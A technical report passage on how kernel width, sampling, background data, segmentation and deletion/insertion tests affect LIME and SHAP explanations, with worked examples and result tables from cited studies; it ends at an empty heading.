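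For a rejected applicant, a changed sign could mean that a feature described as a weakness now appears as a strength. But the test doesn't show how often this would happen to an explanation's top features. Coefficients close to zero can change sign between two runs at the same width, so the 20% combines the effect of the width with sampling noise. Amoukou and Brunel don't report a comparison of runs at the same width, which would help separate the two.

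Shrestha and colleagues used five datasets and three types of model to measure how well LIME's linear fit matched the model near each input. They tried kernel widths from 0.1 to 4, as well as the default. The table shows some of the average errors (root mean squared error) in the predicted probabilities.

| Dataset and model | Width 0.1 | Width 0.3 | Width 1 | Default width | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
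| Wine, random forest | 0.041 | 0.118 | 0.156 | 0.376 | 0.545 |
| Credit, neural network | 0.032 | 0.153 | 0.269 | 0.650 | 0.876 |
| Breast cancer, neural network | 0.219 | 0.418 | 0.521 | 0.985 | 0.742 |
| Liver, naive Bayes | 0.047 | 0.449 | 0.088 | 0.025 | 0.023 |

A probability lies between 0 and 1, so always predicting 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.5. At the default width, LIME's error exceeded 0.5 in 4 of the 15 combinations of dataset and model. The error usually grew with the width, but in the last row it was largest at width 0.3 and smallest at width 4.

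LIME's error would probably be lower on its own perturbed copies of the input, because the test points came from a region centred on the input and the two rival methods also trained on points from such a region. A low error doesn't guarantee a useful explanation. Over a very small region the model's output may hardly change, so a surrogate whose coefficients are all zero could match it closely.

### Automatic widths and better sampling

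OptiLIME, by Visani and colleagues, chooses the kernel width for each input. LIME's linear model usually fits better with a narrow kernel, but a wide kernel uses more of the perturbed copies and gives coefficients that change less when LIME runs again. The user sets a target $R^2$ for the fit, such as 0.9, and OptiLIME searches for the largest width that reaches it.

The OptiLIME paper demonstrated the trade-off between fit and stability on a curve with one feature. Fit fell and stability rose as the width increased, although both measures were noisy. The paper also explained the predicted risk of death for two people in NHANES, an American health survey, using a model with 79 features. In these explanations, one extra year of age raised the prediction by 3.56 points for a 65-year-old and by 0.79 for a 49-year-old. The model may well treat the two differently, but OptiLIME also used a smaller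 width for the younger person, so the coefficients describe neighbourhoods of different sizes.

The method relies on fit steadily worsening as the width grows, which is not always true. For $x^3 - 3x$ at 0, $R^2$ falls to zero at a spread of 1 and then rises toward 0.6, because the cubic term dominates far from the input. A target of 0.9 gives a slope of −2.13, a sensible local answer. But if the target is 0.55, spreads of 0.72 and 3.2 both meet it exactly, with slopes of −1.42 and 27.8, and the rule to take the largest width that reaches the target would select 3.2. For the two wines that Gaudel and colleagues plotted, no width would have reached a target of 0.9.

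S-LIME replaces LIME's sampling method instead. Gaudel and colleagues draw all the perturbed copies from a distribution around the input, with the kernel width as its spread, and weight them equally. A small width then produces many copies close to the input, whereas in LIME it leaves only a few with meaningful weight. As the width shrinks, S-LIME's coefficients approach the model's slope at the input. On the Compas dataset, Gaudel and colleagues compared each method's top features with those that a logistic regression used. S-LIME found all of them and LIME found 52% on average, each at the width where its own linear model fitted best.

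The slope at the input is useless for a model whose output changes in steps. One of the decision trees that priced the five flats uses only floor area. It would normally switch prices halfway between neighbouring flats, so the price it gives the 70 m² flat would stay the same between 60 and 85 m². If S-LIME's copies stay within that range, every coefficient is zero, even though the price depends entirely on floor area. On Compas, S-LIME did no better than LIME at finding the features that a decision tree used. Gaudel and colleagues recommend a larger width or a rule-based explanation for such models. They also found that the best width for three inputs to the same neural network ranged from 0.0001 to 0.02, so a width that works well on average can still be a poor choice for individual inputs. S-LIME doesn't work for text, because it needs values between "word present" and "word absent".

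GLIME, which Tan, Tian and Li introduced in 2023, also draws its copies from near the input. Shrestha and colleagues describe its sampling as locally unbiased, meaning the copies are centred on the input. For $x^3 - 3x$ at $x = 2$, sampling around the input with a spread of 0.5 gives a slope of 9.75, much closer to the true 9 than the −0.18 from LIME's default. LEMON, a related method that samples from a ball around the input, had an average error 47% lower than LIME's in Shrestha and colleagues' tests. But the user still has to choose the size of the neighbourhood. At $x = 0$, where LIME's copies are already centred on the input, better sampling would still give slopes of −2.25, 0 or 9 depending on that size, only with less noise.

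BayLIME, a 2021 method by Zhao and colleagues, adds prior knowledge to the regression. The user supplies an expected coefficient, perhaps from another explanation method, and BayLIME reports a weighted average of this value and the fitted one. LIME's ridge penalty works the same way, with an expected value of zero. Suppose a user expects a slope of −2 for the cubic at 0 and gives this nine times the weight of the fit. Spreads of 0.5 and 2 then lead to slopes of −2.03 and −0.9, whereas the fit alone gives −2.25 and 9. The explanation depends much less on the width, but mainly because it reflects the user's expectation. If that expectation is wrong, BayLIME can be wrong at every width.

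### Which width fits which question?

None of these methods can find a correct width from the model alone, because the width determines what range of inputs the explanation should cover. The three slopes of the cubic accurately summarise the same curve over different ranges. Raising $x$ from 0 to 0.5 lowers the output by 1.375, while raising it from 0 to 3 increases it by 18. Someone who can change $x$ only slightly needs the narrow neighbourhood, which would mislead someone considering a large change.

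We can't choose the kernel width by fit alone either. For a smooth model, $R^2$ is highest in a tiny neighbourhood, and an explanation at that scale is useful to an engineer who worries about small measurement errors. But an applicant who wants to know whether earning 10,000 more would help needs a range of about that size, even if a straight line fits it less well. If the prediction falls and then rises within that range, no single slope can describe it, and an ICE curve would answer the applicant's question better than any setting of LIME.

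## How much depends on samples, segments and reference data?

Running LIME again at the same kernel width can't show whether the width was a good choice. It does show how much the result owes to the random draw of perturbed copies. These two sources of error behave differently. Write $\hat a_n$ for a score from $n$ samples, $a_\infty$ for the score that the same settings would give with unlimited samples, and $a^*$ for the answer the user wanted. If the estimates scatter evenly around $a_\infty$, then

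$$E\big[(\hat a_n - a^*)^2\big] = \frac{\sigma^2}{n} + (a_\infty - a^*)^2$$

where $\sigma^2/n$ is the variance between runs. Four times as many samples halve the typical random error. The second term comes from the settings, and more samples leave it as it is.

The alarm with a backup sensor has both kinds. If we estimate its Shapley values from random orders of the two sensors, each sensor gets 0 or 1 in each order, so the standard error is 0.05 with 100 orders and 0.005 with 10,000. The estimate settles at 0.5, but occlusion still gives 0, and more sampling won't remove that difference.

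### LIME from one run to the next

Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME: Stabilized-LIME for Model Explanation*, measured LIME's random error on breast cancer data with 30 features. (This report calls their method Stabilized-LIME to distinguish it from the unrelated S-LIME of Gaudel and colleagues.) The model was a random forest of 500 trees with an accuracy of about 95%. They used LIME to explain its prediction for one test case 100 times, each time generating 1,000 synthetic points and selecting the five most important features. Only three features appeared in every explanation, and their order varied.

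They also measured agreement among 20 runs with the Jaccard index, the number of features that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. The table adds their results for a neural network that predicts sepsis from hourly hospital records, where LIME selects from 600 features.

| Features compared | LIME, breast cancer | Stabilized-LIME, breast cancer | LIME, one sepsis case | Stabilized-LIME, same case |
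|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.37 | 1 |
| Top 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.29 | 1 |
| Top 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Top 4 | 0.66 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| Top 5 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 1 |

In the breast cancer case, the same two features always took the top two places. An index of 0.61 for first place means that one of them came first in 15 of the 20 runs and the other in five. A doctor who ran LIME only once could not have known about the other ranking.

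The instability comes partly from how LIME chose its features here. It used LASSO, a regression that adds features one at a time, each time taking the one that correlates best with the remaining error. If two candidates are nearly tied, which one is added depends on the random draw, and the choice affects every later step. Zhou and colleagues checked this on a formula with known slopes, which were about 18, 11.3, 10.9, 5.2 and 5 at the point they explained. LIME's agreement fell below 1 only at the two near-ties, to 0.82 for the top two features and 0.79 for the top four.

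Stabilized-LIME tests each choice before accepting it. It estimates the probability $p$ that a new draw would reverse the order of the two best candidates. If $p$ exceeds a limit $\alpha$, it increases the number of samples to

$$n' = n\left(\frac{Z_\alpha}{Z_p}\right)^2$$

where $Z_p$ is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability $p$. If the chance of a reversal is 20% after 1,000 samples and the limit is 5%, the method needs about 3,800 samples. At 40% it needs about 42,000. Two features with exactly equal effects would need infinitely many, so Zhou and colleagues set a cap of 10,000 for the breast cancer data and 100,000 for the sepsis data.

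*Green LIME* (Stadler, Müller and Harman, 2025) points out that random error can also reverse the sign of a coefficient. Suppose a coefficient would settle at 0.02 with enough samples, and its standard error with 1,000 samples is also 0.02. The coefficient would then be negative in about 16% of runs, compared with about 2% with 4,000 samples. Each sample requires a query to the model, so a company that explains every prediction needs many queries. Stadler and colleagues therefore use the theory of experimental design to pick fewer, more informative points.

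Setting a random seed makes the output identical each time but doesn't reduce the error. It only repeats the same draw.

### Two thousand coalitions out of a billion

Thirty features have $2^{30}$, or about 1.07 billion, possible coalitions. By default, Kernel SHAP evaluates 2,048 coalitions plus two for each feature, according to the SHAP package's documentation. For 30 features, that is 2,108 coalitions, or about one in 509,000. With up to 11 features, the default is large enough to cover every coalition.

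The fraction makes the sampling look worse than it is, because coalitions don't count equally in the regression. The 60 that contain only one feature, or all but one, carry 26% of the total weight. *Shapley Values: Paired-Sampling Approximations* (2025) explains that if the features don't interact, any sample with enough different coalitions gives the exact answer. The sampling error therefore comes from interactions. In the paper's test on a non-linear game with four players, the estimates approached the exact values as the sample grew.

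For a model with many interacting features, the theoretical guarantees are weak. *Adalina* (2026) gives an upper limit on the number of coalitions that an unbiased version of Kernel SHAP needs for an overall error of at most $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$:

$$\frac{8C^2\,n\log n}{\epsilon^2}\,\log\frac{2}{\delta}$$

Here $n$ is the number of features and $C$ is the largest possible size of the output. The overall error is the square root of the sum of the squared errors in all the scores. For 30 features, a model that outputs probabilities, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 301,000 coalitions. With 2,108 coalitions, the error is only guaranteed to be below 1.2, which is little use when the output can't exceed 1. This is a worst case, and actual errors can be far smaller.

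Differences between repeated runs can be practically zero. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) reports that 50 runs of SHAP on each case gave the same values to within rounding on two of four tabular datasets. On the other two, the values of the less important features overlapped. *Shaping Up SHAP* (2023), by contrast, shows a case from a dataset of dry beans in which Kernel SHAP was unstable when it could report only four features.

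Leverage SHAP, which Musco and Witter introduced in 2025, solves the same regression as Kernel SHAP but gives every coalition size the same share of the samples, then reweights them to correct for this, as *RelShap* (2026) describes. With 30 features, coalitions of one or 29 features get 7% of the samples instead of 26%, which leaves more for the middle sizes. *PolySHAP* (2026) says that this improves the estimates, and also adds interactions to the regression. The interactions target the source of the error, but including all pairs of 30 features raises the number of terms from 30 to 465, and the number of coalitions needed grows with it. In *Adalina*'s worst-case analysis, the bound for the equal-share design grows at the same rate as Kernel SHAP's but has a constant nine times as large, so the bound doesn't explain the design's advantage in practice.

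Another option is to avoid drawing the same coalition twice. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) found that this performed about as well as an improved method that allows repeats. Its more useful contribution may be a way to estimate a standard deviation for each Shapley value by resampling the coalitions already evaluated, which shows users the random error without running everything again.

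One default in the SHAP package causes an error that more samples won't remove. Since version 0.47.0, Kernel SHAP keeps only ten features unless the user changes the setting. If a model adds up 30 features that each contribute 1 to a prediction, twenty of them get a score of zero. The scores must still sum to 30, so the other ten average 3 each instead of 1.

### What the prediction is compared with

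In a linear model, a feature's marginal Shapley value is its coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its mean in the background data. Suppose a credit score rises by half a point for every thousand euros of income, and an applicant earns €50,000. Her income contributes $0.5 \times (50 - 40) = +5$ points if the mean income in the background data is €40,000, but −5 points if the mean is €60,000, so it changes from counting in her favour to counting against her. The model, the applicant and the prediction are the same in both cases, and neither value contains error from sampling coalitions.

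Both statements are correct comparisons. If the background with the mean of 40,000 contains all applicants and the other contains only approved ones, the applicant earns more than the typical applicant but less than the typical approved one. A rejected applicant probably wants to know how she differs from approved applicants, while an auditor might want to compare her with all applicants. It is a mistake to say that income "helped" or "hurt" without naming the comparison group.

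Once the user has chosen a group, using only a sample of its rows introduces random error. If the group has a mean income of 48,000 and a standard deviation of 25,000, the applicant's income of 50,000 should count slightly in her favour. But a random background of 100 rows has a 21% chance of a mean above 50,000, which would give her income's contribution the wrong sign. The chance falls to 13% with 200 rows and 0.6% with 1,000.

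*An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) found that larger backgrounds also gave more consistent SHAP values and feature rankings for a deep-learning model. It recommends using the largest background that computing time allows, up to the whole training set, after a pilot with about 100 rows to estimate that time. The evidence comes from one dataset and one model, but the direction of the effect matches sampling theory. The study also advises checking that the background is representative, which size alone doesn't ensure. For example, a background of ten thousand approved applicants gives precise explanations relative to approved applicants, but not relative to all applicants.

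Computation time pushes users toward smaller background samples, because Kernel SHAP evaluates each coalition on every background row. For the breast cancer data, InterpretML's *Shapley Additive Explanations* page shows a software warning that 455 background rows could be slow, with a suggestion to use a smaller sample or summarize the rows by clustering. At the default number of coalitions, one explanation with all 455 rows would require 2,108 × 455, or about 959,000, model predictions.

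A model's prediction for a summary row can differ from its average prediction for the rows being summarized. Suppose a model outputs 1 (approve) for incomes above 45,000 and 0 otherwise, and the background contains incomes of 20,000, 30,000 and 90,000. The average prediction is one third, so an income of 50,000 gets an attribution of two thirds. If we replace the three rows with their mean of 46,667, the reference prediction becomes 1 and the attribution falls to zero. With a linear model, the attribution would be the same either way.

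A default setting can also determine the comparison group without the user noticing. The R package *kernelshap* calculates exact values for up to eight features, but these are described in its documentation as exact only "with respect to the selected background data". According to ModelOriented's release notes, users have been able to omit the background data since 2024. The package then draws 200 random rows from the data being explained, provided there are at least 50. A bank that used this default to explain only its rejections would compare each rejected applicant with other rejected applicants. If those applicants earn 40,000 on average, an income of 50,000 will appear as a strength in a rejection letter, even if approved applicants earn 60,000.

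### How the input is divided

Image features have to be chosen before sampling begins, and LIME usually uses superpixels. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, tested how much this choice matters when a ResNet-50 classifies scanned invoices, budgets and forms. They compared two superpixel methods, Quickshift and SLIC, with regions based on the boxes that text-recognition software draws around text. In some versions they also divided the rest of the page into a grid.

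The table shows how well the region rankings agreed between runs (Spearman correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement) and how much of the variation in the classifier's output LIME's linear model explained.

| Regions | Agreement between runs | $R^2$ of LIME's line |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.432 | 0.389 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.792 | 0.218 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 |
| Text boxes and 1 × 1 grid | 0.875 | 0.571 |
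| Text boxes and 4 × 4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 |
| Text boxes and 10 × 10 grid | 0.763 | 0.244 |
| Text boxes and 20 × 10 grid | 0.688 | 0.266 |
| Text boxes and 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 |

Finer grids steadily lowered the agreement between runs. The fit also fell at first, from 0.571 to 0.244, then rose slightly. That rise may not be a real improvement, because a linear model with more coefficients can fit more of the noise. With 300 coefficients and 1,000 samples, for example, a regression explains about 30% of the variation in random data.

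Agreement falls because dividing the page into more regions shrinks each region's effect but not the sampling error. If LIME hides each region half of the time, the standard error of a coefficient in an unweighted fit is about $2\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of samples and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the residuals. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and 1,000 samples, this is 0.006 regardless of the number of regions. But if the whole page changes the output by 0.6 and the effect is spread evenly, each of 16 regions accounts for 0.038 and each of 300 regions for only 0.002. With 300 regions, each effect is a third of the standard error, so the ranking is mostly chance. Matching the relative precision of the 16-region fit would take about 350 times as many samples.

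More samples raised the agreement in the study, but they can't fix regions that mix unrelated content. Many of these documents carry identification codes that reveal their class, and classifiers are known to use these codes as a shortcut. Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 images. In 15 of them, LIME with text boxes ranked the code first. With SLIC, the code was among the top five regions in only five of those 15, and its average rank in the other ten was about 39. The team attributes this to superpixels that merge the small code with the blank paper around it. An analyst who relies on superpixels could therefore overlook a shortcut. The comparison includes only cases where the text boxes succeeded, so it doesn't show how often SLIC finds a code that the text boxes miss.

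Telnoff and colleagues also report that the text boxes did best on deletion and insertion tests. These results are harder to compare because each version hides and restores its own regions. Adding a single region for the rest of the page cut the insertion score from 0.764 to 0.179, although the text boxes were the same. The text-box version probably left the rest of the page visible throughout, whereas the other version blacked it out until that region was restored.

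### One flood, several explanations

The same problem arises with satellite radar images. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, studied a network that marks flooded areas in images of 512 by 512 pixels. They changed one patch at a time and measured how much the average probability of water fell in the rest of the area predicted as flooded. This drop is the patch's score, which is positive if the patch supported the prediction and negative if it interfered.

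Schlegel and Hänsch used square patches with sides of 8, 32 and 128 pixels, and superpixels of similar size. Covering the image without overlap takes 4,096 of the smallest patches but only 16 of the largest. Large patches got larger scores because they changed more of the image, so scores from different patch sizes aren't comparable. Large patches also mixed different kinds of ground. If hiding a narrow river lowers the probability of water by 0.03 and hiding its banks raises it by 0.03, a patch that covers both may score zero. Schlegel and Hänsch judged these effects by eye and found that small patches and superpixels followed the rivers better.

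The replacement mattered even more directly, because in radar images a pixel value has a physical meaning. Water, for example, looks dark because it reflects little of the signal back. Schlegel and Hänsch compared five replacements across five groups of similar scenes. They ran a deletion test on each map and tracked the Dice score, which measures the overlap between the predicted and the true flood. A small area under the Dice curve means the prediction broke down early in the test.

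| Replacement | What the maps highlighted | Area under the deletion curve |
|---|---|---|
| Darkest value in the channel | mostly dry land | typically above 0.7 |
| Average value of dry land | water, as support or as interference depending on the scene | 0.6 to 0.7 in three groups, with a much earlier drop in the other two |
| Shuffled pixels | the edges of the water | near 0.7 in two groups, near 0.3 in three |

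The darkest value looks like water, so inserting it into dry land confuses the network and makes the land seem important. But removing that land barely affected the prediction. In one group of scenes, the Dice score dropped only after about 60% of the top-ranked regions had been removed, and in two others only after 85 to 95%. The maps were still very consistent from scene to scene.

With the average value of dry land as the reference, the sign of the result depended on the scene. Water regions interfered with the prediction in one group with a lot of water and supported it in another. Where the maps ranked water first, the Dice score fell to about 0.3 after the first 30% of removals in one group and after the first 10% in another.

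The remaining two replacements use a random value from the surroundings or a random patch from another image. Their maps and deletion curves were similar to those for the average value of dry land. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the dataset is dry land and a random patch usually shows it too. Averaging over repeated draws therefore brings the result close to the fixed replacement. It removes the random error but not the effect of the choice of replacement.

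The results from shuffling pixels show why even a good deletion score needs careful interpretation. In scenes with small patches of water, shuffling destroys the shoreline, which gives the water a high importance score and the map an area under the deletion curve near 0.3. Schlegel and Hänsch suspect that the network reacts to the broken edges and that the map highlights the water correctly partly by coincidence. Replacement values also caused a problem in the deletion test itself, because its first version used random noise, which the network consistently classified as water.

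### Which choices matter most?

Most studies change the regions, the sampling or the attribution formula alone, so a single experiment usually can't show which of the three has the largest effect. In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) combined them in more than 300 ways and explained three image networks' predictions on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, which took close to a billion model calls. They scored each explanation by removing pixels in two orders, least important first and most important first. The score is the network's average confidence in the first case minus its average confidence in the second, and a higher score is better.

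The table shows the average scores in percent. PDA uses the average drop in output when a segment is hidden, and RISE uses the average output when it is visible.

| Sampling | Altered images | PDA | LIME | SHAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One segment hidden at a time | up to 50 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Random half of the segments | 50 | 16.0 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 16.0 |
| Random half of the segments | 400 | 22.9 | 24.1 | 22.3 | 22.9 |
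| Random half of the segments | 4,000 or 8,000 | 25.6 | 25.8 | 24.0 | 25.6 |
| Smallest and largest groups first | 400 | 9.0 | 15.6 | 17.3 | 15.0 |

Pihlgren and Främling conclude that the attribution formula has little effect, while the segmentation and the smoothing of scores across segment borders have a significant effect. The table supports the first claim only when there are many random samples. With 50 samples, LIME and SHAP do much worse than the simple averages because a photograph has about 49 segments, so the regression must estimate 50 numbers from 50 observations, with no extra observations to average out the noise.

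The sampling scheme in the last row imitates Kernel SHAP's order of priority for coalitions, and it did worse than random sampling with the same number of images. For PDA, using 4,000 or 8,000 images raised the scheme's score from 9.0 to 14.7, still below the 16.0 from 50 random images.

The benefit of smoothing is harder to interpret because part of it may come from the test. Without smoothing, all pixels in a segment have the same score, so the test removes them in an arbitrary order. Smoothing breaks these ties. The test also replaces removed pixels with an average colour, which can mislead a network (missingness bias), although taking the difference between the two removal orders offsets some of this.

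### Perfectly stable and still wrong

Conti and colleagues propose a way to report how much of a ranking survives random error. They run a method many times on the same input and collect the scores of each feature into a distribution. For two features with distributions $p$ and $q$, the separation is

$$d(p,q) = 1 - \frac{\int \min(p,q)}{\int \max(p,q)}$$

which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. An explanation is $k$-stable if $k$ is the largest number of top features that are all separated from one another by at least a chosen threshold, which they set at 0.9.

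If both distributions are normal with the same standard deviation, a threshold of 0.9 requires the average scores to differ by about 2.7 standard deviations. Suppose three features average 0.30, 0.26 and 0.25, each with a standard deviation of 0.01 between runs. Only the gap between the first two is large enough, so $k$ is 2. Nine times as many samples would cut the standard deviation to 0.0033 and raise $k$ to 3.

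A value of 2 doesn't guarantee that the same two features rank highest in every run. In the example, the second and third features swap places in some runs, which the definition allows because it compares only features within the top $k$. Conti and colleagues offer a separate check for this, which compares every feature in a group with every feature outside it.

They ran LIME, SHAP and two other methods 50 times on each of 50 cases from four datasets. For a random forest, SHAP's $k$ was at least as high as LIME's in all cases on two datasets, 96% on a third and 74% on the fourth. But all the runs used the same background data. In *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) say an explanation should also withstand small changes to the input, changes to the model and changes to the method's settings. Repeated runs with fixed settings don't test any of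 these.

Conti and colleagues point out that a method gets the highest possible stability if it gives each feature a different arbitrary score and repeats those scores on every run, even if they have nothing to do with the model. Ranking features by column order would achieve this. A correct explanation can also get a low stability score. The correct score for each of the alarm's two sensors is exactly 0.5, so estimates from random orders never consistently rank one above the other, however many orders we draw.

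Real settings can also produce consistent results that give false reassurance. With five bins, LIME gives a linear feature a coefficient of zero, and more samples only bring the estimate closer to zero. For the applicant who earns 50,000, SHAP returns exactly +5 points with one background and −5 with the other, on every run.

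## How can a misleading explanation be detected?

An explanation is harder to check than a prediction because the correct attribution for a trained model is rarely known. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, give this as the reason attribution methods are hard to evaluate. Most researchers therefore use an indirect test: they remove the features that an explanation ranks highest and measure how far the model's output falls. But removing a feature means replacing it with something, so the test relies on the same kind of unrealistic input that may have distorted the explanation.

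### Deletion and insertion tests

A deletion test replaces the features one after another, starting with the highest-ranked, and adds up the model's outputs along the way. An insertion test starts from an input that consists entirely of replacement values and restores the features in the same order. If $u_{1:i}$ is the set of the $i$ highest-ranked features and $\Pi(x,u)$ is the input with the features in $u$ replaced, the two scores are

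$$\text{Deletion} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} f\big(\Pi(x, u_{1:i})\big), \qquad \text{Insertion} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} f\big(\Pi(x, \neg u_{1:i})\big)$$

where $\neg u_{1:i}$ stands for all the other features. A good explanation should have a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

The result of a deletion test can depend on the baseline, as the pricing formula 3 × area + 20 × rooms shows. The formula gives a flat with 80 m² and five rooms a price of 340. With a baseline of zero, removing the area first leaves 100 and then 0, for a deletion score of 100, while removing the rooms first gives 240. A lower score is better, so the explanation that ranks area first wins. With the average flat (78 m² and 3.2 rooms) as the baseline, area first gives 334 + 298 = 632 and rooms first gives 304 + 298 = 602, so the opposite ranking wins. Occlusion produces the winning ranking in both cases if it uses the same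 baseline as the test.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove that occlusion and three other methods get the best possible deletion score on any linear model when the baseline is zero, and that a baseline of added noise favours different methods. Their proof for noise seems to have a sign reversed, since positive noise on a feature with a positive weight raises the output, but the best order still changes with the baseline. They also scored more than 15 attribution methods for a ResNet-50 on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and the methods' deletion ranking changed considerably from one baseline to another.

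The insertion ranking was much steadier, but probably for a bad reason. Picard and colleagues measured how unusual each altered image was by its distance to the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the training data. An insertion test starts with a blank image, so a method can score well by making the image look normal again in as few steps as possible, regardless of which features the network used for the original image.

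In tests, no standard baseline both removed the information and kept the images realistic. An alternative is to generate a separate image for each network, designed to bring the input of the network's last layer to zero. This gave a better compromise between the two goals, although the search isn't guaranteed to find the best image.

*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation on 32 datasets. Feature ablation is occlusion with each feature's average as the baseline. The table shows mean scores for models with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 90 to 95%, on cases that all models classified correctly.

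| Metric | Better if | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Feature ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness estimate | higher | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Selectivity (a deletion test) | lower | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Average sensitivity to small input changes | lower | 0.18 | 1.36 | 0.64 |

The faithfulness estimate measures whether perturbing features changes the output in line with their attributions. Feature ablation calculates its attributions in nearly the same way, so its high score is weak evidence of its quality, as Pereira and colleagues recognise. The three methods score almost the same on selectivity. LIME ranks first on sensitivity, although it ranks last on faithfulness.

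The settings probably explain part of these results. LIME and Kernel SHAP each had only 200 samples, for datasets with 93 features on average, so some of Kernel SHAP's sensitivity may be ordinary sampling error. LIME's kernel width was 0.1, which can leave very few samples with any weight. Sensitivity tests can also mislead when the added noise changes the network's prediction. Kiourti and colleagues added random noise of up to 0.05 to an image's pixels, and the network misclassified about half of the noisy copies. If the explanation changes for those copies, the cause may be the network rather than the explanation method.

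*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) describes the same overlap between method and test for language models. In theory, a method that sets features to zero should be unbeatable on a deletion test that measures the change in probability. The paper instead counts how often the predicted class changes, which weakens that advantage. By contrast, *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) builds explanations by optimising the insertion and deletion scores directly. Because the method is designed to score highly on these tests, evidence of its quality has to come from a different one.

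### Removing features and retraining

A deletion test doesn't show whether the output fell because the model lost information or because the altered input was strange. Sara Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate the two by retraining. Their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), uses the attribution method being tested to rank the pixels of every training and test image. It replaces the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels with the average colour and trains new networks from scratch on the altered images. A larger fall in accuracy indicates a better ranking.

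Removing 90% of the pixels at random cut the original ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.68% to 0.5%. Networks retrained on such pictures reached 63.53%, so the remaining pixels still contained enough information to classify most pictures. Most of the original fall in accuracy therefore didn't come from missing information.

Sara Hooker and colleagues then tested 18 ways of ranking pixels, all based on the network's derivatives, on three image datasets. Three common basic methods did no better than random removal, although they had seemed to work when tested without retraining. Two methods that combine many noisy estimates did far better. These results don't cover LIME or Kernel SHAP. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied ROAR to DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, on small images. The retrained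 networks' accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed.

The main objection to ROAR is that a retrained network is a different model from the original. Sara Hooker and colleagues accept this, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels very likely informed the original network too. If accuracy doesn't fall, either the pixels were unimportant or other pixels contained the same information. ROAR can't distinguish between these two cases until it removes those other pixels as well.

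Their demonstration also shows how far the two models can differ. They generated data with 16 features, only four of them informative about the outcome, and ranked the other 12 first, as the worst possible explanation. As those 12 were removed, accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it stayed level until informative features were removed too.

But all 16 features shared a source of noise, so a linear model can use the other 12 to cancel the noise in the informative four. The original model probably relied on those 12, in which case the supposedly worst ranking was partly right about that model. Like LOCO, ROAR measures which features a learning method needs. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) adds that ROAR shows what matters for a model's accuracy, not for a single prediction.

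Retraining can also produce misleading results. If the removed pixels are exactly those of a dog, they leave a dog-shaped gap, and a retrained network can learn to recognise that shape. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that this leakage of information through the gap's shape strongly affects the results. Their test, ROAD (Remove and Debias), doesn't retrain the network. It fills each gap with noisy linear estimates of the missing pixels, which make the outline harder to detect. ROAD needs up to 99% less computation than retraining, but the original network still has to process images unlike those it was trained on.

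The shape of an explanation can also affect its test result. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) smoothed finished attribution maps with a Gaussian filter before testing them, which improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. The filter uses no information about the network, so it can't have made the maps more informative about what the network does.

### Separating artefacts from evidence

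In 2024, Bluecher and colleagues proposed two scores that deal with unrealistic replacements more directly. Schlegel and Hänsch describe one of them, R-OMS, as the model's confidence in the original class after part of the input has been covered. Unrealistic replacements tend to lower this confidence, so a high score suggests a more realistic replacement.

Suppose we cover the same background regions of a fish photograph, first with a blur and then with black squares. If the model's confidence in "fish" stays at 0.9 with the blur but drops to 0.2 with the squares, the squares have probably introduced an artefact. Confidence is a less helpful test when the covered region contains the fish. Low confidence may then be correct because the fish is missing, while a generative filler that paints a new fish keeps confidence high because it hasn't removed the evidence.

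Symmetric Relevance Gain, the other score Pihlgren and Främling used to compare settings, is the difference in model output between removing the least important features first and removing the most important first. Suppose that, with a neutral replacement, the model's confidence would be 0.4 after hiding the most important half of an image and 0.8 after hiding the least important half. If an artefact lowers both by 0.3, the outputs are 0.1 and 0.5, and the difference is still 0.4.

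The subtraction works only if the artefact is the same size in both orders. Black squares change a bright region more than a dark one, so an explanation that ranks bright regions first gets an advantage that the subtraction doesn't remove. Picard and colleagues calculated the score for 12 attribution methods with ten baselines, and the ranking of the methods still depended on the baseline. They suspect that Bluecher and colleagues found the ranking more stable because their study hadn't tested baselines that remove a lot of information.

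### When explanations disagree

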